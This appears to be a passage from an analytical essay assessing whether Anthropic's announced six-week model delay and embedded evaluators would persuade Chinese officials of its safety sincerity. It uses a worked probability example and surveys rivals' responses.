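The forecast measures how much safer the delay makes the world, but the cost to Anthropic matters more to a rival judging its sincerity. A six-week delay in a fast race probably costs a good deal of money. However, a company that is about to sell shares, faces public pressure, and leads most competitors might think a good reputation is worth the expense.

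Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptical analyst in Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic would hold back for safety's sake. The analyst expects a sincere company to announce a six-week delay half of the time and an opportunistic one to do so a quarter of the time. The announcement should then raise the estimate to 33 per cent, which leaves the analyst still doubtful. A six-month delay would be stronger evidence, because an opportunistic company would be much less likely to accept one. If a sincere company would accept it 30 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 3 per cent of the time, the longer delay should raise the estimate from 20 to 71 per cent.

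The delay answers part of what Sacks and Global Times said in September, since Anthropic slowed some of its own work without waiting for a law. Like OpenAI's pause in August, it also counts against Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down.

However, Beijing has more reason to distrust what the United States would do with its lead than to doubt that Anthropic fears AI. Amodei openly wants China to stay behind, so a Chinese official could be certain that he is sincere about safety and still find the rest of his plan just as threatening. Anthropic also cannot make promises on Washington's behalf, and the president had said twice in September that America would not slow down.

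The evaluators are more informative, but mainly to other American companies. OpenAI complained in November that it did not know whether other developers kept to comparable standards, and evaluators with access to a competitor's training could help it find out. Chinese officials have less reason to rely on a team that an American company chose to admit. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, nobody can measure the frontier, so even a trusted evaluator may be able to confirm that a company followed its safety procedures but not how much it had slowed down.

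OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest change that any rival made in response to Amodei. OpenAI made the promise on the day of the first essay, copying a specific commitment as companies had earlier copied Anthropic's safety policy. Its training pause was a much larger sacrifice, but it began before the essay and followed an incident with OpenAI's own models. Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's plan while pointing to proposals they had already made. The White House also moved slightly toward Amodei's position, since he reports that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. For a government, advocating evaluators is a much smaller concession than agreeing to slow down.

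On 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced its delay, Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown. But advisers do not decide policy, and two days is little time to reconsider a rival's motives. A better test will be whether Chinese officials or developers respond after January, when they can see whether Anthropic kept its word.
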